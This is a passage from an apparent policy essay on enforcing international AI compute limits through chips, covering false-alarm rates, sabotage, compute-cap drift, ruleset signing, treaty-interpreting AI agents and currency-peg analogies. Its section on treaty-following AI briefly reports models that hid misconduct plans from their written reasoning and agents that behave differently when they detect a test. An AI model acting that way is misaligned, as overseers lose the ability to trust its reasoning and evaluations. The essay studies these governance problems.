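With $p$ at 0.047, a missed violation would have to do at least 20 times as much harm as a mistaken shutdown to justify a shutdown after one alarm. That condition is easy to meet if a violation could lead to a catastrophe. If a violation would only give a rival a slightly better model, the device should probably not act on a single alarm.

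### A second check

Designers could require two different checks to agree before anything stops. Suppose the second check also catches 90 percent of violations, gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time, and makes errors independently of the first. False triggers would fall from 3.65 a year to 0.0365, or about one every 27 years. True triggers would fall only slightly, to $0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.162$ a year, so 82 percent of triggers would be real.

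Much of this gain disappears if the two checks share causes of failure. They may use the same clock, for instance, or read the same corrupted log. Let $s$ be the share of the first check's false alarms that have a cause which also sets off the second. The number of false triggers per year becomes

$$3.65 \times [\,s + 0.01\,(1-s)\,] .$$

The last column of the table gives the ratio of $C_{\text{missed}}$ to $C_{\text{false}}$ above which a shutdown is worthwhile. Detection of real violations stays the same in every row.

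| Shared causes ($s$) | False triggers per year | Triggers that are real | Cost ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 82% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 69% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 29% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.84 | 8% | 11 |

If even one false alarm in ten has a shared cause, false triggers are eleven times as common as they would be with independent checks. Making the second check different in kind from the first therefore matters more than making it very accurate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Some use the chips, some use separate devices such as power meters, and others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. A software error is unlikely to affect both a chip and a whistleblower, but whistleblowers and interviewers can't confirm an alarm within milliseconds.

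The second check also lets more violations through. On the original figures, one check misses 0.02 violations a year and two independent checks miss 0.038. Adding the second check prevents about 3.6 mistaken shutdowns a year but adds 0.018 missed violations. It is worth having unless a missed violation does more than about 200 times as much harm as a mistaken shutdown. Two governments could agree about every technical detail and still want different designs because only one of them fears a catastrophe.

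Investigators have been misled by two signs that seemed to confirm each other. On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the treaty banning nuclear tests less than a year earlier. American intelligence had also noticed activity at the site, so US officials suspected a secret test and asked Russia for an explanation. But activity at a test site is common, so it was weak evidence of a test.

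Seismologists later placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site. A smaller tremor had occurred at the same spot about four hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. In early November, a panel of outside experts advising the CIA concluded that the event had not been nuclear. The mistake took about eleven weeks to clear up, but it did little damage because the first reading had not automatically triggered a penalty.

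### When people expect the trigger

An automatic rule can also help cause the event that triggers it. On 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year, China's stock exchanges began using a circuit breaker, an automatic halt to trading. If the main index moved 5 percent, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7 percent, trading ended for the day. The market closed early that afternoon.

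On 7 January the index fell 5 percent within about 15 minutes of the opening, which paused trading. When trading resumed, investors who feared they would soon be unable to sell rushed to do so, and the index reached the 7 percent limit within minutes, less than half an hour after the opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days, and said that it had drawn prices towards the limit. Investors were also panicking because the currency was falling and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to end.

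A cap on each training run wouldn't have this effect, because one laboratory's total doesn't bring another's chips closer to a shutdown. A common expiry date could have it if states came to doubt that the others would sign the next renewal. Each state would then have a reason to finish its most valuable training before the date, and the rush might convince the others that they were right not to sign.

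### Deliberate false triggers

A fail-closed device stops when something it needs is missing, so an enemy can shut it down by blocking what it needs. A saboteur could delay the delivery of licences or interfere with the server that confirms a chip's location. Someone inside a data centre could set off the tamper sensors. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the circuit remotely. Aarne and Petrie worry more about the approvers. A state that had found a way to free its own chips from the controls could refuse to sign the next update and let everyone else's chips shut down.

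The victims might not know for months whether a shutdown was a fault or an attack. In 2022, a railway operator in Lower Silesia, Poland, reported that four of its Impuls trains would not start. Railway Technology reports that the operator had sent them to an independent workshop instead of the manufacturer, Newag, and that the dispute eventually involved 11 trains. According to Railtarget, Newag attributed the problem to a "safety system", although 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. The workshop faced a penalty for every day of delay, so it hired the hacking group Dragon Sector.

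404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* describes code that stopped a train once its GPS tracker showed it had been in an independent workshop for a certain number of days. After getting the first train running, the hackers spent several months finding out why the trains had stopped, and they discovered the coordinates of repair workshops in the software. Newag, the manufacturer, denies disabling the trains. If the hackers are right, Newag's customers at first mistook a lock the company had hidden in the trains for a technical fault. States that rely on each other's chips might make the opposite mistake and take a technical fault for an attack.

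*No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, from the leading AI chip designer, Nvidia, argues more broadly that built-in off switches "create single points of failure" and would help hackers. It points out that Nvidia's chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as in data centres. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read the messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the project failed.

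The company has a commercial interest in this argument, because foreign customers may not want to buy chips that another government can turn off. Part of the argument also doesn't apply to the proposals discussed here, because it is about controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. Petrie and Aarne want a public design that rival states can inspect and that no single state can change. But the warning about a single point of failure applies to public designs too. Signatures from several states would not have stopped the CrowdStrike crash if all of them had approved the same faulty file.

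One of Petrie and colleagues' two proposals for limiting the damage is to let a chip accept a licence from any of several authorities. Suppose that each of three authorities fails to issue a licence on time in 1 percent of cases, independently of the others. If a chip needs all three signatures, it will lack a valid licence at about 3 percent of renewals. If any one signature is enough, it will lack one about once in a million renewals. Accepting any one signature protects much better against accidents and blackmail, but it also lets each of the three authorities keep a violator's chips running. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action, which has a similar drawback. And if all three authorities use the same faulty signing software, the chance of a mistaken shutdown rises back towards 1 percent.

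The other remedy is a baseline ruleset, under which authorities would approve the most popular models as permanently safe. Most chips that only run finished models could then work without a licence. If licences lapsed, new training would stop, but hospitals and businesses would keep the AI services they already used. This would greatly reduce $C_{\text{false}}$, making it easier to justify acting on uncertain alarms. But the approval would be irrevocable, and Petrie and colleagues warn that a model's dangers may be discovered long after its release.

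## What happens when the rules no longer fit the world?

A device can keep enforcing a rule perfectly after the rule has stopped making sense. States might choose a cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP, for example, because larger training runs seemed too risky with the methods they knew. But developers keep finding better algorithms and training data. Each year they need less computation to build a model of a given ability, so an unchanged cap permits increasingly capable models.

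### How fast a compute limit drifts

In February 2026, Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess is that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

If the yearly factor is $g$, after $t$ years a run of $C$ FLOP achieves what would have taken $C \times g^t$ FLOP at the start. A cap of $C$ FLOP would therefore have to fall to $C / g^t$ to hold the permitted capability steady. The table applies this to a cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP after three years.

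| Yearly gain ($g$) | FLOP that a run at the cap would have taken with the original methods | Cap that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $8 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 10 | $10^{29}$ | $10^{23}$ |
| 50 | $1.25 \times 10^{31}$ | $8 \times 10^{20}$ |

By Ho's best guess, three years after the states signed, a laboratory could obey the cap and still train a model that would have taken a thousand times the capped amount of computation at signing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would need more than four years to make the same gain through larger training runs alone.

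The range is wide because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training computation secret, and models soon reach the top scores on any one test, so researchers end up fitting trend lines to a handful of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate of two- to sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its headline figure by one way of averaging and sixteenfold by another. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI.)

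These rates also come from years in which training runs were growing quickly, so they may be too high for a world with a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In runs of $10^{15}$ FLOP, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation for the same result, but in runs thirty times larger it needed 26 times less. If better methods help mainly in larger runs, a cap on runs will slow the drift. Ho calculates that the paper's results imply a 2.23-fold gain a year at $10^{23}$ FLOP, or 11-fold over three years instead of 1,000-fold.

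That lower figure is shaky too, because it extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments and leaves out better training data, which Ho thinks explains a large part of recent gains. Larger models wrote some of that data, and existing models could keep writing it after a cap took effect. Models fairly clearly improve somewhat even with a fixed amount of training computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that used about the same amount and finds a median gain of about 0.4 units a year on its own capability scale.

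*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, but this is the price of running a finished model, and it also reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, but gives most weight to the computation needed to run models. Neither figure is suitable for adjusting a cap on training, because both mainly reflect changes in running models. Cheaper hardware does matter for a cap, because it lets more groups afford a training run at the limit. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 49 percent more chip performance each year, so after three years such a run would cost less than a third as much.

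### Does the limit have to follow?

Aarne and Petrie are less worried about drift than one might expect from these numbers. Better methods also help the developers with the most chips, who stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defences. An agreement could therefore govern whichever models are the most advanced at the time, instead of holding capability at a fixed level. This argument is weaker if every training run has the same cap, because then no developer can train a much larger model than the others.

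Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concludes that the limit must come down, but that lowering it will eventually stop working. If a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, controls on data centres would no longer help. Barnett, who works at MIRI, would therefore restrict research into better methods as well. Chips cannot enforce restrictions on research, so that part of the agreement would depend on interviews with researchers and on intelligence work.

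States could write the expected decline into the ruleset, for example by cutting the cap tenfold every year. But if the actual decline were twofold a year, the cap after three years would be 125 times stricter than they had intended, and if it were fiftyfold, the cap would be 125 times looser. Someone would still have to measure the actual decline and correct the cap.

### When the rule forbids something safe

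One answer to drift is to start with a very low limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. That is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025. Ho's best guess is that better methods would let a training run within the limit match DeepSeek-V3 in less than six months.

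A low limit makes the opposite mistake, banning harmless work, more likely. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The draft would let people keep using these models but would forbid anyone to train even a harmless new model on that scale. After the states sign, researchers may also find ways to make safe some capabilities that seemed dangerous at the time. Scher and colleagues would therefore let an international technical body approve exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that it judges safe, unless the United States or China objects.

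A chip with a fixed ruleset can't make an exception for a harmless medical model, so it would keep blocking the model until the states agreed on new rules.

### Who can change the ruleset

Aarne and Petrie describe a basic design for these updates. A few major states or blocs act as approvers, and the manufacturer stores their public keys in each guarantee processor during assembly. The chip accepts a new ruleset only if every approver has signed it, so no single state can rewrite the rules against a rival.

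Every approver can veto a change to the limit. When approvers disagree about the danger, the least worried one can block lowering the limit, and the most worried one can block raising it. A larger group of approvers protects better against abuse, but it takes longer to agree and is more likely to include someone at either extreme.

An owner who preferred the old ruleset could decline to install a new one, even if it was signed. So every ruleset has an update lifetime, for example three months, which a clock on the chip tracks. If the owner hasn't installed a newer ruleset by then, the chip goes into lockdown. Early rulesets might last only a month, so that engineers could replace faulty ones quickly.

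The expiry date makes the veto far more powerful. If a ruleset were permanent, an approver that refused to sign would only keep things as they were, but when a ruleset expires, a refusal eventually stops everyone's chips, including the approver's own. The approver that depends least on its chips can hold out longest and demand concessions in return for its signature. The chips also lock down if the talks fail without any blackmail.

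Aarne and Petrie consider the view that this might be desirable, since a technology that affects everyone should perhaps advance only if every major state consents. The view is more plausible if chips that only run existing services would keep working.

### Extending the old rules

To prevent hostage-taking, the basic design lets a majority of approvers extend the life of the current ruleset. Talks can then fail without stopping the chips, but approvers gain a new way to cheat. Suppose they all sign a stricter limit. If one signature is enough for an extension, an approver can also secretly extend the old ruleset and use it in some of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a stricter ruleset exists.

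Requiring more signatures for an extension makes it harder to extend the ruleset secretly but makes hostage-taking easier. If there are $n$ approvers and an extension needs $m$ signatures, any $m$ of them can extend the ruleset secretly, and any $n - m + 1$ can block an extension. These two numbers always add up to $n + 1$. With three approvers, the choices are as follows.

| Signatures an extension needs | Approvers who could extend secretly | Approvers who could block an extension |
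|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Under majority rule, any two of the three could hold the other to ransom.

Aarne and Petrie suggest technical remedies for secret extensions. Chips could prove to other states which ruleset they are running, although a government could report some chips lost in transit and run them in a hidden data centre. Or each approver could keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and rejects conflicting rulesets. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. It would be difficult to design a processor that rejects a secret extension but still signs an urgent replacement for a faulty ruleset.

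Extensions also favour states that want a looser limit, because the old cap loosens while it remains in force. At a tenfold yearly gain, it loosens by a factor of about 1.8 every three months, so these states can get what they want by letting the talks fail.

Scher and colleagues' draft instead lets the head of the technical body change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approves it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and each could veto the change. A deadlock would restore the old limit without stopping any chips. The expiry protects against a rash official, but if the change was a necessary tightening, the two governments would have only a month to approve it before the dangerous work became legal again.

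### Votes, ratchets and rules about future rules

States could replace unanimity with a supermajority, so that a change passes with $k$ out of $n$ votes. A state could then block a change alone only if it held at least $n - k + 1$ votes. If a change needed 67 votes out of 100, for example, a state would need 34 to block it. A supermajority could therefore force a leading developer to share its technology if the developer's state held too few votes to block the change. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a blocking share, which would restore their vetoes. A state might still accept the risk of being outvoted if it thought it could one day need a majority to restrain another state.

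Another option is a ratchet, which allows the rules to become looser but never stricter. It is easy to build. Rulesets never expire, and owners install a new one only if it gives them more freedom. Nobody can shut chips down by refusing to sign, and owners do not have to worry that a later update will make their chips report on them. But nobody can force owners to fix a security flaw.

A ratchet makes sense only if the first ruleset is very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine that a serious accident has convinced governments that advanced AI is dangerous but left them unsure how dangerous. The governments ban all computations above a moderate size and add exceptions as they learn what is safe. This works well for rules that forbid too much, but the approvers have no way to lower the threshold if better methods make runs below it dangerous.

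Ratchets are a simple case of rules about future rules. States might more readily accept majority voting if the chips rejected any ruleset that discriminated against a particular country. But a rule can discriminate without naming a country, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that engineers could define fairness precisely enough for a chip to test it. A numerical restriction, such as a ban on changing the cap by more than a factor of ten at once, would be easier to test. It would prevent some abuses, but also a larger cut in an emergency.

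### Updates every ten minutes

Three months may be far too long if an AI system is already causing a catastrophe. David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, argued in the talk *flexHEG* that approvers should be able to change the rules "every 10 minutes maybe", so that the chips could help in an emergency. Dalrymple would also let a quorum of approvers change the quorum itself, so that an agreement between a few countries could grow without new hardware.

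Rulesets must expire quickly if emergency updates are to take effect quickly, because an unwilling owner could keep a new ruleset from reaching a chip until the old one expired. Binding that owner within ten minutes would require rulesets that expire about every ten minutes, and any longer interruption in delivery would lock down the chips. Dalrymple's design reduces this risk somewhat, because satellites or other transmitters could broadcast the rules to data centres that send nothing back.

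A schedule like this has 144 signing rounds a day. A government can't consult its scientists, lawyers and allies in ten minutes, so it would have to give the signing key to an officer on duty or to a program. If a program signs, officials lose control over what the rules are as well as when they apply. Governments could agree beforehand on a few emergency rulesets and let the officer choose among them, but this works only for emergencies that somebody has foreseen.

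Dalrymple also wants owners to be able to trust that nobody will restrict their chips except under published policies. An owner could hardly read and challenge a policy that took effect ten minutes after publication. One compromise would allow sudden restrictions but make them temporary, as Scher and colleagues do, and require slower agreement for anything permanent.

### What happened with smart contracts

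Dalrymple compares this update mechanism to a smart contract, a program that automatically carries out an agreement's terms. Smart contracts usually run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. People have used smart contracts for years with real money at stake, so they offer practical experience with automatically enforced agreements.

The legal scholar Jeremy Sklaroff examined the drawbacks of smart contracts in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2017). Ordinary contracts are often vague, which saves a great deal of work. A supplier can promise "reasonable efforts" without listing every possible difficulty. If circumstances change, the parties can renegotiate, or one can overlook a breach to preserve the relationship. The parties to a smart contract have to foresee the difficulties and provide for them in code, and the program carries out the terms even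 if they would all now prefer something else.

The best-known failure is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In spring 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Its terms gave the code priority over any explanation in ordinary language. On 17 June an attacker exploited an error in the withdrawal code. The program sent money before it reduced the recipient's balance, so the attacker could keep requesting the same money. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, into an account that the fund's rules locked for about four weeks. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the code had allowed the withdrawals, so the money was rightfully theirs.

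Ethereum's developers first planned to freeze the money with a software update, but abandoned the plan after researchers found that it would expose the network to attack. On 20 July most of the people who ran the network switched to new software that changed the ledger and moved the money to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. A minority objected that nobody should rewrite a ledger that was meant to be unchangeable. They kept running the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

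People could rescue The DAO because they controlled the computers that ran the contract and could install different software. A guarantee processor is meant to prevent people from replacing its software this way. If a ruleset contained a comparable error, an approver that profited from it could refuse to sign the repair. The DAO's investors were also lucky that the stolen money stayed locked for a month. A state that used a faulty ruleset to train a forbidden model could copy the model immediately, and correcting the ruleset later would not remove the copies.

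### Letting an AI system interpret the treaty

If fixed code is too rigid, an AI system might apply the text of a treaty instead. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy AI agents that obey their government except where an order would violate a designated treaty. Before acting, the agent would look for treaty provisions its plan might breach, interpret them and estimate the risk of a breach. It would refuse to act if that risk exceeded a level the parties had agreed on.

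The proposal concerns the conduct of AI agents in general, such as those a government uses for cyber operations or military planning. Applied to AI development, it could reduce drift. A treaty could prohibit training a model "capable of automating AI research", and the agent would apply that phrase to methods invented after the states signed. It could also recognise that a large medical model was harmless. Rival states might need fewer intrusive inspections if they could verify that each other's agents were following the treaty.

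The article acknowledges that language models may change their answer when the wording of a question changes slightly, and that they sometimes invent legal sources. In a 2025 experiment, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in an international law competition. The judges gave the arguments average to superior scores but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity. AI systems have improved since then, so such errors may become rare.

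Even an agent with better legal skills might favour the government it works for. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to tell users what they want to hear. One government's agent might therefore choose a strained interpretation that permits what that government wants, while its rival's agent reaches the opposite conclusion. By contrast, two chips with the same ruleset would at least block the same computation.

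An agent's written reasoning may not reveal such a bias. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about customary international law, which lawyers establish from what states do and what they believe the law requires. The models described this method correctly, but further questions about how they had reached their answers revealed that they had searched the literature broadly and relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports from non-profits. Training can make this worse. In other experiments, models that researchers penalised for openly planning misconduct learned to leave the plans out of their written reasoning.

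States could accept an agent without knowing how it reasons, provided they had tested it on many cases and were all satisfied with its answers, much as people judge a court partly by the consistency of its rulings. But an agent may behave differently when it detects a test, and nobody may have thought to include the cases that matter most. The parties could refer disputes to an arbitral body, which would bring human judgement back into the process.

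Even a perfect interpreter would lack some of the facts. Scher and colleagues chose a FLOP limit only because nobody can reliably predict a new model's capabilities before training. An agent applying a ban on dangerous capabilities couldn't reliably predict them either, so it would have to guess or wait until the model existed.

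## What do hard currency pegs show about rules that cannot bend?

No state has lived under an automatic compute limit, but many have fixed their exchange rate so firmly that they could not adjust it when circumstances changed. Some of these pegs ended hyperinflation and lasted for decades, while others deepened a recession and then collapsed. Economists have derived a simple condition for when a government gains by giving up discretion.

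### How a hard peg works

A central bank that pegs its currency promises to exchange it for another currency, or for gold, at a fixed price. If many people want to sell, the bank has to buy the currency back with its foreign reserves or raise interest rates until people prefer to keep it. Under an ordinary peg, the government can choose a new price when defending the old one becomes too painful, but under a hard peg, a law or institution leaves it little or no freedom to do so.

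One common form of hard peg is the currency board. The Cato Institute's *Bulgaria and Bosnia After Ten Years* explains that a currency board exchanges domestic money at a fixed rate and must hold enough foreign reserves to cover all the money it issues. New domestic money enters circulation only when someone brings in foreign currency, so in principle the board can't finance a government's deficit. When investors take their money out, the supply of domestic money shrinks and interest rates rise, whether or not officials think the timing is right. Bulgaria introduced a board in 1997, and the Financial Times, as quoted by RFE/RL, said the country had joined those that "throw away the keys to monetary policy".

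### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if a government would choose to announce it today but would no longer want to carry it out when the time came. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. The government wants no houses there and would rather not pay for dams. But if people did build, its best response would be to protect them. Builders know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. A law against building there would have avoided the expense. Similarly, if a company expects governments to relax a compute limit once a huge data centre stands half idle, it has a reason to build the data centre.

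Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a drug, the public would be best off if every manufacturer could copy it, but if the government allowed this, few new drugs would be developed. Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker in these examples is neither stupid nor short-sighted. The policymaker makes the best decision available at the time, yet the overall result is worse than under a rule.

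Monetary policy works similarly. Workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. Unexpected inflation then makes labour cheaper, so firms hire more people. A government that wants more jobs is therefore tempted to create inflation after promising not to. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

A government that cares about its reputation may resist the temptation to inflate even without a formal rule. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, construct an example in which reputation partly substitutes for such a rule. Inflation settles between the rate under discretion and the rate under an ideal rule, and it is closer to the discretionary rate when the government cares less about the future.

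### When a strict rule beats discretion

The standard model of this trade-off uses the following quantities:

- $\pi$ is inflation, and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected when they set wages.
- $y$ is output, measured from its normal level.
- $k$ is how far above normal the government would like output to be. It measures the temptation to cheat.
- $b$ is how much the government cares about output compared with inflation.
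- $\varepsilon$ is a surprise, such as a bad harvest. It is zero on average and has variance $\sigma^2$. The government observes it before acting, but by then workers have already set their wages.

Output depends on unexpected inflation and on the surprise, and the government wants to keep its loss $L$ as small as possible:

$$y = \pi - \pi^e + \varepsilon, \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}\pi^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}b\,(y-k)^2 .$$

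Under a strict rule of zero inflation, everyone expects zero inflation and output simply equals $\varepsilon$. The expected loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}b\,(k^2 + \sigma^2).$$

Under discretion, the government observes $\varepsilon$ and chooses the inflation rate that minimises its loss, taking expectations as given. That rate is

$$\pi = \frac{b\,(\pi^e + k - \varepsilon)}{1+b} .$$

People expect the average of this, which works out at $\pi^e = bk$. Output is then $\varepsilon/(1+b)$. Discretion therefore softens every shock, but it also produces average inflation of $bk$, which creates no extra output because everyone saw it coming. The expected loss is

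$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,b(1+b)k^2 + \frac{b\,\sigma^2}{1+b}\,\right].$$

Comparing the two losses, the strict rule is better exactly when

$$\sigma^2 < (1+b)\,k^2 .$$

A rigid rule works better than discretion when the temptation is large relative to the surprises. If $b$ and $k$ are both 1, the two have the same expected loss at a variance of 2. With a variance of 1, the expected loss is 1.00 under the rule and 1.25 under discretion. With a variance of 4, it is 2.50 under the rule and 2.00 under discretion.

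*Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) applies the same model to currencies. It assumes constant foreign prices, so a permanently fixed exchange rate amounts to a zero-inflation rule and beats discretion under the same condition.

The result depends on the assumption that the government always wants output above its normal level. Orphanides (1999) drops this assumption and lets inflation adjust slowly. If discretion provides useful flexibility in that setting, a rule is best only in some circumstances.

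### Between a strict rule and discretion

In this model, the ideal policy would respond to each surprise without trying to push average output above normal. Inflation would be $-b\varepsilon/(1+b)$, which means some inflation in a slump and some deflation in a boom. Holding a government to this policy is hard because outsiders often can't verify how bad a surprise was, so a government that wanted more output could falsely report a slump.

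*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff 1985) proposes a compromise, delegating the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Average inflation falls, but the banker does too little when a large shock hits, so Rogoff concludes that the banker's weight on inflation should be large but finite. In the model above, this means a banker with a smaller $b$ than the public's. If the public's $b$ is 1, the best banker has a $b$ of about 0.31 when the variance is 1 and about 0.53 when it is 4, so the best banker is less strict when the variance is higher.

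| Arrangement | Expected loss, $\sigma^2 = 1$ | Expected loss, $\sigma^2 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Discretion | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Best conservative banker | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| Ideal policy | 0.75 | 1.50 |

In both cases the banker does better than either extreme. The government can do better still by keeping the power to dismiss the banker at some loss to itself. In ordinary times that loss deters the government from using the power, but in an extreme crisis the government would accept the loss, so the banker gives way before being dismissed.

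Another compromise allows free choice up to a limit. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2003) studies a person who is tempted to overspend but also learns things no outsider can check, such as how urgent a purchase is. Under fairly general conditions, the best rule sets a minimum level of saving and leaves the person free to choose any level above it. Anyone who wants to save less than the minimum would be overspending whatever their circumstances, so there is nothing to gain from allowing it. The same reasoning supports a spending cap for governments.

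Suppose a year is either good or bad, and public spending is worth 1.5 times as much in a bad year. Amador and colleagues' result implies that if the government gives the future less than two-thirds of the weight it deserves, it should have to spend the same amount in good and bad years. With a milder bias, it should have some choice over spending, and with a small enough bias it could choose freely.

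A compute limit resembles a government spending cap in that developers may do as they like below it. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) reports that 92 countries had fiscal rules in 2015, up from seven in 1990, but that governments complied with their limits only about half the time.

Some of these breaches may be desirable. Halac and Yared ask what limit is best when society can impose only moderate penalties, which also hurt society. Under a condition on how shocks are distributed, the best rule is a single limit with the maximum penalty for any breach. If penalties are weak and very large shocks are rare, society should set a fairly tight limit and accept that the government will break it and incur the penalty when such a shock arrives. Stronger penalties justify a tighter limit, lead to fewer breaches and leave society better off. That counts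 in favour of chip enforcement, but the model assumes that society never penalises a government that stays within the limit.

### How an escape clause can invite a crisis

An escape clause lets a government abandon its rule in an emergency. To stop the government from using the clause whenever it likes, the arrangement has to penalize the politicians who invoke it, perhaps through lost votes or prestige. Obstfeld warns that people's expectations can make such a clause fail even when the penalty is well chosen.

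This example uses the model above, with $b = k = 1$ and invented shocks. Eight years in ten are normal, one brings a slump ($\varepsilon = -3$), and one brings a boom ($\varepsilon = 3$). The variance is 1.8, so a strict rule is slightly better than discretion, with an expected loss of 1.40 against 1.45. Now suppose the government can abandon the rule whenever it wants, but its leaders incur a personal penalty of 1 if it does.

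Suppose people expect the government to abandon the rule only in slumps. They then expect inflation of 0.21. In a normal year, abandoning the rule would reduce the loss by only 0.37, less than the politicians' personal cost of 1, so the government keeps its promise. In a slump, abandoning it would reduce the loss by 4.43, so the government uses the clause as intended. The expected loss, excluding the personal cost, falls to 1.19.

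But suppose the economy and the clause stay the same, and people expect the government to abandon the rule in normal years too. Expected inflation rises to 1.09, and workers demand higher wages. If the government kept the rule in a normal year, those wages would cause unemployment. Abandoning the rule would reduce the loss by 1.09, slightly more than the personal cost, so the government abandons it, as people expected. The expected loss is 1.56, worse than under a strict rule or complete discretion.

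A personal cost of 2 would rule out the bad outcome and still allow escape in a slump. A cost above about 4.4 would deter escape even in a slump, making the clause useless. Choosing the right cost therefore requires detailed knowledge of the economy, which Obstfeld says nobody has in practice.

Obstfeld's own examples use a continuous range of shocks, and in one of them the same clause can lead to three different results. In the best, people expect the currency to lose 0.39 percent per period, and the government devalues 13 percent of the time. In the other two, they expect losses of 3.0 and 4.4 percent, and by Obstfeld's formula the government devalues about 83 and 99 percent of the time. Obstfeld measures the harm in each case by how much larger the shocks would have to be to do the same harm under an ideal policy. For a permanent peg, they would have to be 100 percent larger. For the clause,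 they would have to be 87 percent larger in the best case, but 240 and 329 percent larger in the others.

Obstfeld was writing about the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, whose members kept their currencies within agreed bands but could realign them. In September 1992 investors sold so many pounds and lire that Britain and Italy left the system, and in August 1993 most of the remaining members widened their bands to 15 percent on either side. In a later paper, Obstfeld argues that earlier theories explain little about this collapse because they ignore how governments respond to markets. A change in expectations alone can make a fairly credible peg fragile, so some crises happen only because investors expect them.

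A larger penalty for breaking a rule deters governments from cheating, but it also falls on those that break the rule for a good reason. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, observe that stronger commitments carry larger penalties, and that this is a key reason policymakers hold back from making such commitments.

### The gold standard

In the late 1920s most large economies fixed their currencies to gold. When the Depression came, a country on gold could not cut interest rates or expand its money supply much without losing its reserves. Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, and the Scandinavian countries soon followed. France stayed on it until the autumn of 1936.

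Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, compared ten European countries. They set both industrial production and the gold value of each currency at 100 in 1929 and examined where they stood in 1935. The line that best fits the data is

$$\text{production} = 153.9 - 0.69 \times \text{gold value of the currency}.$$

The line predicts production of about 85, well below the 1929 level, for a country that had not devalued, and about 113 for Britain, whose currency had fallen to 59. Devaluation made exports cheaper, reduced wages relative to prices and allowed central banks to cut interest rates. France, Belgium and the Netherlands, which had stayed on gold longest, had still not returned to their 1929 production.

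Ten countries make a small sample, and faster recovery might have caused devaluation rather than the reverse. Eichengreen and Sachs reply that devaluation came before recovery in every case. They also think that countries chose their policies largely because of their experiences in the 1920s. Repeated crises of the franc between 1922 and 1926 had made the French so afraid of inflation that they would not consider devaluing before 1936, even though falling prices were hurting their economy.

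Newer research mostly supports this account. The American Economic Association's *Recovering from economic depressions* (2024) summarises a study of 27 countries by Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke. They found that leaving gold made people expect higher inflation, which lowered real interest rates and led to recovery. A simple comparison of output before and after leaving is less clear, because output rebounded strongly in many countries, especially the United States, but kept falling in several others.

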